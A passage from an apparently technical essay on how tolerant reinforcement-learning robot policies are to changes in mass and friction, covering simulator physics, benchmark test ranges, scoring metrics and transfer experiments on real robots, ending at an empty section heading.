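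In this model, a modest shift can do serious damage. The return drops only slightly as long as the settled error ε/(1 − ρ) keeps the robot in states the policy learned to handle. A slightly larger shift can push the robot out of those states, and then it falls. Feedback masks the problem until that point, so a good return at one value of mass or friction is weak evidence of how much more change the policy can tolerate.

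### What a simulator's mass setting represents

Experiments on changed mass mostly edit numbers in a simulator, and "double the mass" can mean several physical changes. MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter gives the equation that the physics engine solves. With its applied forces split into motor and passive ones, and leaving out outside pushes, it reads

M·a + b = τ_motor + τ_passive + Jᵀf

M is the inertia of the jointed body and a is the acceleration of its joints. b combines gravity with the Coriolis and centrifugal forces, τ_passive is the force from springs and dampers, and Jᵀf is the effect of contacts and other constraints on the joints.

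Multiply all masses and inertias by a factor c. M and b both become c times larger, and dividing the whole equation by c restores the original left-hand side:

M·a + b = τ_motor/c + τ_passive/c + Jᵀf/c

Contact forces adjust to whatever keeps the foot from sinking into the floor, and Coulomb's limit constrains only the ratio of friction to normal force, so dividing both by c changes nothing. If the passive forces also grow by a factor of c, only the motors make a difference, and a robot that is c times heavier moves exactly like the original robot with motors c times weaker. The 2 kg pendulum with 15 N·m per radian and damping of 4 behaves like a 1 kg pendulum with 7.5 N·m per radian and damping of 2.

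If a policy never uses more than half of its motors' range, doubling its torques will move a robot of twice the mass in exactly the same way. Only the energy penalty changes. In the Walker2d file reproduced in *2020 01 12 Mujoco*, a full command gives 100 N·m at a joint, so a gait that peaks at 50 N·m on the standard walker is physically possible on one twice as heavy, though a frozen policy may not produce the torques it needs. A draining battery lowers the maximum torque, so it resembles extra mass only when the policy commands more torque than the motor can produce.

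In practice the equivalence is approximate, because scaling the bodies does not change some terms, such as joint damping and "armature", an added inertia that represents the spinning parts of the motor. Both are small in Walker2d, where the joints have a damping of 0.1 and an armature of 0.01. At 10 radians per second, the damping torque is 1 N·m.

The same equation shows how loosely extra mass resembles stronger gravity, the comparison that Stanton and colleagues draw. Gravity, a separate setting in MuJoCo, alters only one part of b, so the two changes agree about static loads and differ about almost everything that moves:

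| | All masses and inertias doubled | Gravity doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Torque needed to hold a given lean | Doubles | Doubles |
| Acceleration that a given extra torque adds | Halves | Same |
| Time in the air after a given take-off speed | Same | Halves |
| Friction ratio needed for given braking on flat ground | Same | Halves |

Doubling either the mass or gravity makes the pendulum unstable under a policy that applies 15 N·m per radian of lean, since m·g·l is 19.6 in both cases. Once the pendulum starts to fall, its lean doubles every 0.85 seconds with doubled mass and every 0.74 seconds with doubled gravity. The last row of the table matters for a robot on the Moon, where the same body presses on the ground with a sixth of the force. Braking at 1.5 m/s² takes a friction ratio of 0.93 there, compared with 0.15 on Earth. Testing a lighter robot on Earth would not reveal this difference,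 because the required ratio does not depend on mass.

Stanton and colleagues mention scaling the masses but not the inertias, which MuJoCo stores separately. According to MuJoCo's documentation, users normally scale the two together, because inertia is a sum of mass times squared distance. Scaling one alone is allowed but implies that the mass is distributed differently. In the standard models, MuJoCo calculates inertia from the shapes of the parts only when it compiles the model, so editing the masses later does not update the inertia.

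Doubling a link's mass without its inertia is like fixing a compact lump of metal at the link's centre. For a uniform rod that swings about one end, this raises the resistance to swinging by a factor of 1.75, whereas doubling both would raise it by a factor of 2. The difference is moderate, but the simulated robot is then equivalent neither to the old robot in stronger gravity nor to a copy made of denser material. According to the documentation, such edits are safe only if the user also calls mj_setConst, which updates the quantities MuJoCo derived from the old values. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* also describes a built-in alternative that sets the total mass and scales masses and inertias together.

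Pinto and colleagues changed only the mass of the torso. Doubling the hopper's torso from 3.53 to 7.07 kg makes the whole robot 23% heavier and raises its centre of mass when standing from about 0.60 to 0.72 metres. Doubling the mass of every part makes the robot 100% heavier but leaves the centre of mass in place. No single change in motor strength can reproduce the effect of the heavier torso. A "mass scale of 2" on two graphs can therefore refer to two quite different robots, and the top-heavy one is closer to a machine carrying a load on its back.

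### What a friction setting represents

A friction coefficient describes a pair of materials, such as rubber on wet tile, but simulators usually give each surface its own coefficient and combine the two by a rule. According to MuJoCo's *Modeling* chapter, that engine uses the friction of the surface with the higher priority setting, or the larger of the two values if the priorities are equal. A modeller can also define a pair of surfaces explicitly, which overrides this rule.

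Lowering the friction of one surface may therefore have no effect. In the Walker2d file, the floor has no friction value of its own and takes the general default of 0.7, while the feet have 0.9 and 1.9. If an experimenter sets the floor to 0.05 to imitate ice, the contacts still use 0.9 and 1.9, and the policy would pass the test with its return unchanged. To make the floor slippery, the experimenter has to lower the feet's friction as well or give the floor a higher priority.

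Stanton and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying every surface's friction coefficient by the same constant. This also multiplies the larger of the two coefficients at each contact, so the friction there changes by exactly that constant.

The same change in friction may affect the walker's two feet differently. Stanton and colleagues used version 3 of the environment, in which the friction coefficient is 0.9 for the right foot and 1.9 for the left. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announcement lists this difference as a model error that has been fixed, and both feet now have 1.9. Halving all friction in version 3 leaves 0.45 under the right foot and 0.95 under the left, so a gait that needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.5 slips only on the right foot. The same gait wouldn't slip in version 5, where halving leaves 0.95 under both feet.

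Other simulators combine the friction values of two surfaces differently. In a question archived on the Robotics StackExchange page *setting individual friction coefficient among three models*, a user of the Gazebo simulator cites its documentation as taking the smaller of the two values. Under that rule, an icy floor is slippery whatever the foot is made of, and raising the friction of only one surface may have no effect. The same edit can therefore be a severe shift in one simulator and no shift in the other.

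The rule also matters for the "world friction" that some papers list for the hopper. If the term means the floor's own coefficient and the foot stays at 2.0, halving it in MuJoCo has no effect under the default rule. If it is a multiplier on every surface, halving it halves the grip. A reader can tell which is meant only by checking the code or measuring the sideways force at which the simulated foot begins to slide.

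## Which changes are realistic, and how performance across them is scored

A frozen policy may keep its return with 10% more mass and lose most of it with 60% more, so its apparent tolerance depends on which parameter values an experimenter tests. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019) notes that researchers commonly pick these values by hand. In that paper's cart-pole task, the robust policy was trained against three pole lengths and then tested on three altered versions of the task that were not used in training. This procedure does not require the chosen values to match a real machine.

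### Benchmark ranges

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, tests the hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d robots at four levels of severity. The levels change gravity, the robot's "morphology" or the gearing of its motors by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, up or down. Equal percentage changes can have unequal physical effects. Because extra mass acts much like weaker motors, cutting the gearing to 0.6 times its normal value resembles a 67% increase in mass, while raising it to 1.4 times resembles a 29% decrease. These tests vary ground friction only for a simulated racing car, whose track has between 0.6 and 1.2 times its normal grip.

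Stanton and colleagues test larger changes, plotting returns at up to about twice the standard mass for Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, 4 times for HalfCheetah and 16 times for Ant. They raise friction to about 2 or 4 times the standard value, depending on the robot.

The widest ranges come from work on worst-case training. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) varies HalfCheetah's torso mass from 0.1 to 7.0 kg (nominally 6.36 kg) and friction from 0.1 to 4.0 (nominally 0.4). More than 90% of the torso range is lighter than the standard robot, and more than 90% of the friction range is above the standard value. An average score over this set therefore mostly reflects performance with a light torso and very high friction. The torso can gain only 10% in mass, although a user who loads a robot would make it heavier.

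In the same paper, the hopper's torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 3.0 kg, which excludes the standard 3.53 kg. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* lists the same range. It also lists a maximum mass of 31 kg for the pole of an inverted pendulum, compared with a nominal 4.90 kg.

Wide ranges help compare training methods, because a test that every method passes cannot separate good methods from bad ones. Suites such as *RRLS* fix the ranges so that different research groups run the same test. But the results are weak evidence of how well one of these robots would perform with a parcel on its back.

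### Measured variation

*Dynamic and Friction Parameters of an Industrial Robot* (2021) describes tests of joint friction in two robot arms of the same model. Each arm ran for about two hours on four different days, after at least eight hours of rest. Friction was up to 70% higher in a cold joint than in the same joint once warm. Running the arms heated the joints from about 15 °C to 50 or 60 °C, and friction settled within one to two hours. The estimates of mass and inertia barely changed.

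Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026) cite a similar figure in *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots*: friction parameters change by 40% to 60% for a temperature difference of 50 °C. In their own experiments, a large gearbox warmed from about 20 to 50 °C just by turning without a load. They then recorded its cooling for 12 hours. A robot that rests overnight will therefore go through much the same shift every morning. Standard industrial robots have no temperature sensor in the gearbox, so a policy on such a robot could not measure this temperature directly.

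The size of this shift in percent depends on whether the modeller measured the joint cold or warm. Cold friction is 1.7 times warm friction, which is a 70% rise from the warm value but only a 41% fall from the cold one. A test range of plus or minus 40% therefore almost covers the daily cycle if it is centred on the cold value, but stops well short of a cold start if it is centred on the warm value.

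Wear seems to matter less than temperature, at least until something breaks. *Modeling and Experiment Design for Identification of Wear in a Robot Joint* (Bittencourt and Axelsson, 2014) reports that, in accelerated wear tests, uncertainty about temperature and load changed friction more than wear did. During the tests, which used two arms, a mechanical fault suddenly raised the friction in one joint by about 32%, roughly half the effect of a cold start. Wear data are expensive to collect, since the experiments described in *Incipient fault diagnosis for robot manipulators based on evolution of friction characteristics* run a robot under high load for months or years until it fails.

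Most of the benchmark tests above vary the ground and the body but not joint friction. Chen and colleagues vary joint damping on a simulated arm that pushes objects, but over a very wide range, from 1/50 to 1800 times the standard value.

How much a payload can realistically add to a machine's weight depends on the machine. The two industrial arms each weigh 27 kg and can carry at most 3 kg, so a full load adds 11%, whereas a lorry can weigh more than twice as much full as empty.

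Rule-of-thumb friction coefficients in vehicle engineering are 0.7 to 0.9 for a tyre on dry asphalt, around 0.5 on wet asphalt and around 0.1 on ice, though speed, tread and temperature all affect them. Going from a dry road to ice removes almost 90% of the grip. The racing-car test removes at most 40%, which corresponds to rain. In a separate test on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, Chen and colleagues set the friction coefficient directly. Their simulator draws it from between 0.2 and 1.1 during training, and they test at 0.1, about the grip of ice.

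Absolute values are easier to judge than multiples. A graph that shows the hopper and HalfCheetah at a "friction scale of 0.5" compares a mild test with a hard one. Halving the friction of the hopper's foot takes it from 2.0 to 1.0, which is still grippier than a tyre on a dry road, but halving HalfCheetah's friction takes it from 0.4 to 0.2, somewhere between wet asphalt and ice.

| What varies | Source | Multiple of the usual value |
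|---|---|---|
| Gravity, morphology or gearing of three simulated robots | Chen and colleagues | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Track grip of a simulated car | Chen and colleagues | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| All masses of the simulated Ant | Stanton and colleagues | up to about 16 |
| Torso mass of HalfCheetah | Zouitine and colleagues | 0.02 to 1.1 |
| Friction of HalfCheetah | Zouitine and colleagues | 0.25 to 10 |
| Weight of a real arm, empty to fully loaded | *Dynamic and Friction Parameters of an Industrial Robot* | 1 to 1.11 |
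| Friction in a real joint, warm to cold | *Dynamic and Friction Parameters of an Industrial Robot* | 1 to 1.7 |
| Grip of a tyre, ice to dry asphalt | Rule of thumb | about 0.1 to 1 |

Chen and colleagues compared some of their test levels with a real two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. They found a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians in its hardware logs. Both values fall on the second of the four test levels, so the first level is milder than the real robot and the last two are harsher. Test levels for mass could be compared with measurements from scales in the same way.

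### Changes that come together, fast or slow

A realistic range for each parameter doesn't guarantee realistic combinations. Suppose a robot arm is a uniform 10 kg rod, 1 m long, that swings from a shoulder joint and picks up a 1 kg object at its far end. The total mass rises by 10%. The torque needed to hold the arm level rises by 20%, because the object is twice as far from the shoulder as the arm's own centre of mass. The inertia, or resistance to swinging, rises by 30%. Multiplying the arm's mass and inertia by 1.1 in a simulator would raise all three by 10%, understating the change in inertia by a factor of three.

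The object also affects joint friction. *Learning-based adaption of robotic friction models* (2023) reports that friction in joints with Harmonic Drive gears, a compact type common in robot arms, depends on load torque as well as temperature. So one small object changes mass, balance, inertia and joint friction at once, in proportions that the laws of mechanics largely determine.

Test sets that give every parameter its own range don't preserve these proportions. The set that Zouitine and colleagues use for Ant includes a robot whose front left leg weighs 10 grams and whose front right leg weighs 3 kg. No plausible load or fault would produce that robot. If a policy scores worst there, its worst score doesn't measure how well it tolerates benign shifts.

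Chen and colleagues combine milder shifts on the hopper. They randomly sample friction, link masses and motor gearing for each episode, and add pushes, torque noise and a delay. The ranges come from OmniH2O, an existing humanoid system, and link masses vary from 0.81 to 1.17 times their standard values. Both algorithms they tested kept less than half of their nominal score under the combined shifts. Even so, the floor is never slippery, because the lowest friction multiple, 0.38, reduces the foot's friction coefficient from 2.0 to 0.76, about that of dry asphalt.

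Timing matters as well. Zouitine and colleagues object to the usual worst-case analysis because it lets the parameters take any value at each step, whatever they were a moment earlier. A pendulum's rod could be light now and heavy a fraction of a second later. They limit the change per step instead:

‖z(next step) − z(this step)‖ ≤ L

Their example of such a gradual change is a rod that loses mass or stretches as it wears. They rescale each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and set L to 0.001 in their main tests, so a parameter can still cross its whole range in 1000 steps. On the hopper, that takes eight seconds, during which the torso's mass could grow from 0.1 to 3.0 kg. In another test L is 0.1, so ten steps are enough.

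Real wear is far slower. According to the thesis *On Modeling and Diagnosis of Friction and Wear in Industrial Robots*, it may take several years to become significant, although it can then progress rapidly. Warming is faster, but it also changes friction very little within an episode. The two industrial arms heated up with two time constants, one of two to three minutes and one of 20 to 30 minutes. Even if the faster one governed the entire 70%, friction would change by less than 5% of its warm value in eight seconds. A sensible test for temperature and ordinary wear therefore holds z constant within an episode and varies it between episodes.

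Tests for ice need to change the friction during an episode, because the friction coefficient can fall from 0.8 to 0.1 between one footfall and the next. Starting each episode on ice only tests whether the robot can walk there. The dangerous moment in use is the first step onto the ice, when the robot still has the speed and lean of its dry-ground gait. A policy that can walk on ice could still fall at that step.

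Existing software can test both shifts that last a whole episode and shifts that happen during one. Chen and colleagues' tools can change a parameter as a step, a ramp or a wave. One of their hopper tests keeps the motor gearing at 80% throughout, and another lowers it to 80% gradually over 1000 steps. In Xu, Yang and colleagues' *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, users can draw new values for gravity and key friction once per episode or at every step. A new friction value per episode could represent a different piano, but drawing a new gravity value at every step changes gravity 20 times a second, which no piano player would encounter.

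*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) recommends isolating the effect of a sudden change by running the same policy twice with the same random seeds and introducing the shift halfway through one run. In a deterministic simulator the two runs are identical up to that point, so any later difference in return is due to the shift.

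### From a curve of returns to a score

Write G(z) for the return that a frozen policy earns under parameters z. A plot of G(z) against mass or friction is called a robustness curve. Comparing two policies usually means reducing each curve to a number, and there are at least six ways to do it:

- The **mean return** is Σ w(z)·G(z), where the weights w(z) add up to 1.
- The **worst return** is the smallest G(z) in the test set.
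- The **conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the mean over the worst fraction α of the total weight. It equals the mean return when α is 1 and approaches the worst return as α shrinks.
- The **share of nominal return kept** is G(z)/G(z₀), where z₀ stands for the training parameters.
- The **shortfall** is G*(z) − G(z), where G*(z) is the return of a policy retrained for z.
- The **weighted integral** is ∫ G(z)·w(z) dz. With one parameter and equal weights, it is the area under the robustness curve.

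An invented example shows how the scoring methods differ. Two policies each control bodies with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the nominal mass. Policy A gets returns of 2000, 4000, 1500 and 500, and policy B gets 2400, 3000, 2600 and 1000. Policies retrained for each mass would get 2600, 4000, 3000 and 1100.

| Score | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return, equal weights | 2000 | 2250 |
| Worst return | 500 | 1000 |
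| CVaR, worst half, equal weights | 1000 | 1700 |
| Share of nominal return kept, averaged over the three shifted masses | 33% | 67% |
| Largest shortfall | 1500 | 1000 |
| Area under the curve | 3375 | 3650 |
| Mean return, weights 0.05, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05 | 3475 | 2830 |

B wins on every score except the last, where most of the weight is on the nominal mass.

The choice of score can also change which method ranks first in real data. Zouitine and colleagues divided each parameter's range into ten and ran five episodes at each of the 1000 combinations. On Ant, policies trained with domain randomization had a mean return of 7501 and a worst return of 20. Policies trained with M2TD3, an algorithm that optimises for the worst parameters, had a mean of 5577 and a worst return of 2323.

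The worst return is a simple score, but one absurd combination of parameters can determine it, and so can chance. Suppose a policy does equally well in all 1000 environments, and single-episode returns scatter around its true return with a standard deviation of 300. The lowest of the 1000 five-episode averages will still be roughly 430 below the true return. A finer grid lowers the score further, although the policy is the same. CVaR, which Fujimoto and colleagues mention among the reliability metrics that earlier researchers recommended, suffers less from this problem because it averages over many bad cases.

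Scoring policies by the share of nominal return they keep can favor those that perform poorly to begin with. A policy that barely moves may earn 500 at every mass and so keep 100%. The ratio is also unreliable when returns are near or below zero, as they can be for HalfCheetah. Chen and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each return so that two fixed reference values map to 0 and 100. For the hopper, these values are −20 (a random policy) and 3234 (an expert policy).

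Zouitine and colleagues use a relative scale, on which an ordinary policy scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. The scale can be used to compare methods, but it doesn't measure how well any of them performs in absolute terms. In the hopper's worst environment, a score of 1 corresponds to a return of 274, about 7% of Gymnasium's threshold of 3800 for solving the task.

Only the shortfall shows how much of a drop in return is due to the policy and how much to the limits of the body. At twice the nominal mass, B keeps a third of its nominal return, but a retrained policy would earn only 100 more. At 1.5 times the mass, A falls 1500 short, so a better policy clearly exists. The shortfall is slow to measure because it requires a specialist policy trained for each environment. Zouitine and colleagues took about 14 hours to train one ordinary policy on a desktop computer, so training a specialist for each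 of their 1000 environments would occupy that machine for over a year and a half. The specialists may also be imperfect, in which case the true shortfall is larger than the measured one.

Stanton and colleagues measure returns at a set of masses or friction values, join the points with straight lines, and divide the area under the curve by that of an ordinary policy. A result above 1 means greater robustness. On this measure, B scores 1.08 relative to A. They prefer the area to the worst return because it depends less on the range tested. If the range includes masses at which every method fails, all methods get the same low worst return, but those masses add almost nothing to the area. The mean return does depend on the range, and doubling the range by adding only such masses would halve it.

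The argument also assumes that a failed episode earns about zero. This is roughly true for the hopper, because a fall ends the episode. A HalfCheetah episode continues after a failure, and the ordinary policy of Zouitine and colleagues had a worst return of −546. When failed episodes earn negative returns, widening the range keeps lowering the area.

All six scores assume that z stays constant. If conditions change while the robot works, the order of the returns matters too. Fujimoto and colleagues plot three hypothetical agents that face steadily worsening shifts and each have an average return of 10. One agent's return holds steady, another's declines slowly, and the third's starts highest and ends lowest. An operator who plans to keep the robot for years should avoid the third agent, but can't identify it from the average return alone.

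### Weights as a claim about the world

The last row of the table reverses the ranking by changing only the weights, not the policies or the bodies. Using those weights means assuming that the robot will have its nominal mass 80% of the time. Using equal weights also means making an assumption, that the robot is as likely to have twice its nominal mass as to have its nominal mass.

A has the higher mean if the robot spends more than 40% of its time at its nominal mass, and B does if it spends less, assuming the rest of the time is split equally among the other three masses. An operator can find out how much time the robot spends at its nominal mass by logging its loads for a few weeks.

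An engineer's caution can matter as much as the load forecast in choosing a policy. With the same weights of 0.05, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, but with CVaR as the criterion, B scores better for any worst fraction up to about 36%, and A scores better beyond that. Two engineers who agree on how often each load will occur can therefore still choose different policies.

The scale of a graph's axis implies how much weight each change gets. The Ant curves of Stanton and colleagues extend to about 16 times the standard mass. If each unit of mass counts equally, robots more than eight times the standard mass account for half of the range, and robots between one and two times the standard mass account for about a sixteenth. If each doubling counts equally, the two groups have the same weight. Chen and colleagues sample the link masses of their pushing arm with equal weight per doubling, from 0.03 to 32 times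 the standard value, but only about a fifth of the samples fall between half and twice the standard mass.

Nobody has reliable weights w(z) for every shift. A factory can weigh its parcels, and weather records show how often a town freezes, but there are no records for a floor the robot hasn't visited yet. Reporting the whole curve G(z) is therefore more useful than reporting any single score, because readers can apply the weights that suit their own site.

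### Return beside safety

Weighting conditions by frequency alone also understates rare harm. Ice on 1% of days barely affects the mean return, even if the robot falls down a staircase on each of them. A larger weight for ice would not fix this, because the fall may barely reduce the return.

A hopper that crashes can get the same total reward as one that stays up. At each step, the reward is roughly one point plus the forward speed in metres per second. A hopper that runs at 2.8 metres per second and crashes after 500 steps therefore earns about 1900 points, as does one that travels at 0.9 metres per second and stays up for all 1000 steps. The first hopper loses only the points it would have earned after the crash, because the reward has no penalty for damaging the robot or injuring someone.

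In one of the tests by Chen and colleagues, a robot arm opens a drawer under fourteen altered conditions, such as a heavier cabinet or a more slippery handle. Two policies each succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, so success rate alone does not distinguish them. However, one kept the strain on the arm's joint limits within the permitted level in 84% of episodes, while the other never did.

A safety score also depends on how the experimenter counts violations. Xu and colleagues offer three methods: whether any violation occurred in a time step, the proportion of monitored parts in violation, and how far those parts exceeded their limits. Suppose one policy bends a joint 1% past its limit on 100 steps, and another bends it 200% past the limit once. The first policy has 100 times as many violations, but the second has twice the total excess and is more likely to snap the joint.

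Average cost can also mislead. If the safety budget is 20 units of cost per episode, a policy that incurs 0 in half of its episodes and 39 in the other half averages 19.5, which is within the budget, even though it exceeds the budget in half of its episodes. The share of episodes within the budget, which Chen and colleagues report for the drawer, shows these violations.

Return and safety must also be measured at the same values of z. For the humanoid, Chen and colleagues report return under five severe shifts, including very low friction and 50% heavier links, but report the survival rate under a range of motor delays. A reader cannot tell from those two numbers whether a policy that earned a high return under very low friction also kept the humanoid upright there.

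## Why tolerance has to be established before deployment

Measuring return and safety across a range of masses and friction values takes time, and an operator might prefer to skip it: install the policy that scored best in training, watch how it does, and correct it if it struggles. Stanton and colleagues hold that policies must accommodate benign shifts before anyone deploys them. An argument for that position needs four premises:

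1. The physical constants in use will differ from those in training.
2. A policy's return in the nominal environment does not reveal how sensitive it is to such differences.
3. Nobody can list or measure all the differences beforehand.
4. Correcting the policy after it has failed is slow, costly or dangerous.

Each premise rules out an easier alternative. If the constants stayed the same, the policy would have nothing to tolerate, and if the training score revealed sensitivity to changes, nobody would need further tests. If engineers could list every difference, they could train for exactly those conditions. If failures were easy to correct, engineers could wait for them to happen and fix them then. The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because the consequences of a failure vary so much from robot to robot.

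### Two machines of the same design

The first premise is easy to accept for a policy trained in simulation, since every simulator approximates the physics. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, tested it in a harder case by training policies on a real robot and then moving them to a copy of that robot.

The robot plays Atari video games through an ordinary joystick. Three motors move the stick and press the fire button, while a camera films a small screen that shows the game, with coded markers beside it that give the reward. About 15 times a second, the agent picks one of eighteen joystick actions. It learns on the hardware, without a simulator of the robot. In a first experiment, the agent trained on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo for five and a half hours per run, with four or five runs per game. It learned all six games in about 145 hours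 of play, without human intervention.

In the transfer test, agents learned each game for six hours. The experimenters then ran the stored policies on the robot and joystick used for learning, and on a second pair of identical design. In all six games, the policies did worse on the second pair. The loss was largest in games that need precise timing. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept missing the ball by a small margin.

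Javed and colleagues plot the losses without giving numbers, so the clearest result is that all six cases showed a loss. If the two bodies were equivalent, that would happen by chance one time in 64. The measured delays suggest why timing matters. The system takes about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames of the game, to move the joystick after the screen changes, so a policy has to learn to act ten frames early. On a body that was 17 milliseconds slower, every action would arrive one frame late.

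The swap changed the whole body at once, so the constant responsible can't be identified from this experiment. It could be friction in the joystick or the motor positions, which the builders set by hand. In the published settings, a push to the right turns the motor 82 encoder steps from neutral and a push to the left turns it 123. The second machine may also have been worse than the first. In two games, the learning algorithm kept running after the switch and performance on the new body improved, so that body could support better play than the transferred policies had managed. This is only partial evidence against a worse machine, because extra practice might have raised the scores on the first body too.

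Industrial-quality hardware shows the same effect. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, recorded the commands for one movement of a Franka Research 3 robot arm, then replayed them on that arm and on a second arm of the same model. The average position error was 6.3 mm on the original arm and 32.6 mm on the second. They attribute such differences to wear, manufacturing variation and set-up details such as cable tension. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trains policies on data from many robots of one model, assumes this variation and tests only on two robots that supplied no training data.

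Different constants do not always cause trouble. *LeLaR* (2025) describes a satellite controller that trained entirely in simulation and then turned a real satellite in orbit to the commanded directions. However, a satellite has no contact with the ground, which is the hardest part of the physics to model. The first premise is only that the constants will differ, and whether a given policy tolerates the difference is a separate question.

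### What a score in training conditions leaves out

In the earlier pendulum example, two policies did equally well at the nominal mass, but only one tolerated a much heavier rod. Friction can also drop a long way before a hopper's return changes.

Lee and colleagues provide a physical example. They took π0.5, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, and fine-tuned it in two ways to lift a box onto a desk. The first version outputs commands for the arm's controller. The second outputs the displacement Δp that the gripper should make, and a small linear model converts this into a command:

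command = W·Δp + b

The matrix W and the offset b come from less than a minute of random movements on the arm. After each step, the software compares the command it sent with the resulting motion and adjusts W and b. Both versions learned from human demonstrations instead of rewards, but their commands pass through the same motors and joints as any other policy's.

| Condition | Commands directly | Displacement, then conversion |
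|---|---|---|
| Original arm, 90 g box | 98% | 96% |
| Second arm of the same model | 18% | 84% |
| Box weighing 530 g | 0% | 92% |
| Controller gain halved | 25% | 95% |
| Controller gain raised by half | 0% | 100% |

Under the training conditions, the two versions differ by only two percentage points, and the slightly better one fails under all the other conditions. It closed the gripper on the heavier box but could not lift it. The other version lifted the same box with the same model of arm, so the shift meets the achievability condition. A thousand more trials with the 90 g box would not have revealed this difference between the versions.

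A change in terrain can also reverse the ranking of policies for walking robots. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), a four-legged Unitree Go2 ran an ordinary PPO policy and two policies trained to be cautious to different degrees. The PPO policy walked fastest on flat ground. On a ramp, the moderately cautious policy did best, while the most cautious one failed to climb it in 30% of attempts. Evidently, a policy trained for caution still has to be tested on the particular change.

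A training score is informative if training already covers many masses and floors. Such a score measures tolerance before deployment, so relying on it is consistent with the need to establish tolerance in advance.

### Calibration, and why the list stays incomplete

The strongest case against the third premise comes from engineers who fit their simulators to the hardware. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) does this for Boston Dynamics' four-legged inspection robot. The method uses two statistical measures of the difference between the distributions of real and simulated data, and a search algorithm adjusts the simulator's unknown or hard-to-measure parameters to reduce that difference. Policies trained in the fitted simulator ran at more than 5.2 metres per second, over three times the top speed of Spot's default controller, and coped with slippery surfaces.

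Calibration makes the shift smaller, but it describes one robot at the time the data was recorded. Joint friction in the industrial arms discussed earlier, for example, differed by up to 70% between a cold start and a warm joint. A fit can also recover only the constants that affected the recorded motion, so data from a gait that never slips cannot be used to determine how much more grip the floor could provide. Engineers can measure that floor's grip by making the robot slip on purpose, but they still won't know the grip of the next customer's floor.

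Wear is hard to predict, even for people who are looking for it. Javed and colleagues set out to build a durable robot and put every moving part on ball bearings. Screws still worked loose, the plastic gears inside the motors wore out, and a plastic connecting part broke in one build. After they fixed those problems, the joystick wore out, which surprised them because people use the same joystick for long periods without trouble. They traced the wear to the robot's abrupt movements. With their factory settings, the motors reacted so strongly to position errors that they jerked the stick from one position to the next. Gentler settings solved this problem, but they also meant that a motor that failed to reach its position quickly could draw a very large current and need a manual restart.

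Engineers can establish tolerance to differences that nobody can list, partly because many causes act through a few constants. Oil, dust, rain and a worn sole all lower the friction coefficient, so a test at a coefficient of 0.2 covers them without anyone having to predict which will occur. Similarly, a heavy load and a weakened motor both reduce the torque available per kilogram. Such tests establish tolerance only over a stated range of these constants. They don't show that the robot will tolerate a change in something else, such as a new delay in its electronics.

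### Whether large pretrained models already have the tolerance

Models like π0.5 learn from many scenes and often from several kinds of robot, so they might tolerate new conditions without special effort. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot policies, most of them pretrained models of this kind, on simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. It defines 42 types of change, of which 22 are in place when the episode starts, such as a moved object or a tilted camera, and 20 occur during it, such as an obstacle that appears in the arm's path. The goal stays the same throughout, and reviewers checked each of the 1,648 altered tasks six times to make sure it remained feasible. These requirements closely match the same-task and achievability conditions for a benign shift.

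On eight evaluation tasks, the policies succeeded in 64% to 98% of unaltered episodes. Their average success rates fell to between 34% and 71% under the changes made at the start, and to between 35% and 82% under those made midway. The midway changes also reversed the ranking of two models, FastWAM and π0.5. FastWAM succeeded more often on the unaltered tasks (97.8% versus 93.3%) but less often under midway changes (70.1% versus 73.8%).

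Combining two changes reduced success far more than either change alone. Five policies each succeeded at least 69% of the time when the fit between an object and its container changed and at least 86% of the time when an object changed colour, but only 9% to 13% of the time when both changed. If the two changes had caused failures independently, success rates would have stayed above 60%. However, all five scores are close to one in eight, the score a policy would get by solving one of the eight tasks and failing the rest, so some of the combined tasks may have been nearly impossible for any policy.

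*LIBERO-Pro2.0* holds mass, inertia, friction, stiffness and damping fixed, even when it changes the table's texture. Its closest equivalents to a physical shift are a miscalibrated joint or tool, a joint that suddenly jumps to a new angle, and faults in the timing or delivery of commands. Five policies examined more closely still succeeded in 63% to 93% of episodes after a joint jumped. But with a fixed delay or a changed control rate, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded at most 5% of the time, and the other two 72% and 87%. The size of the change varies by task, so these figures don't show how the policies would handle a particular robot's delays.

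The benchmark therefore leaves open whether pretrained models tolerate a heavier load, a question that Chen and colleagues' library also addresses with altered physics. In a direct test of one model on one task, the success rate with the 530 g box was 0%. The size and variety of the model's training data were evidently not enough to make it tolerate that load.

Targeted training helped with the changes that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* covers, but unevenly, and someone had to choose those changes beforehand. Fine-tuning π0.5 on 800 demonstrations with altered conditions and 800 ordinary ones raised its average success under five families of change from 47.9% to 70.1%, on tasks left out of the fine-tuning. More than two thirds of the gain came from one family, obstacles in the path, where success rose from 20% to 96%. Success with miscalibrated cameras rose only from 8% to 21%.

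### Correcting the policy after it fails

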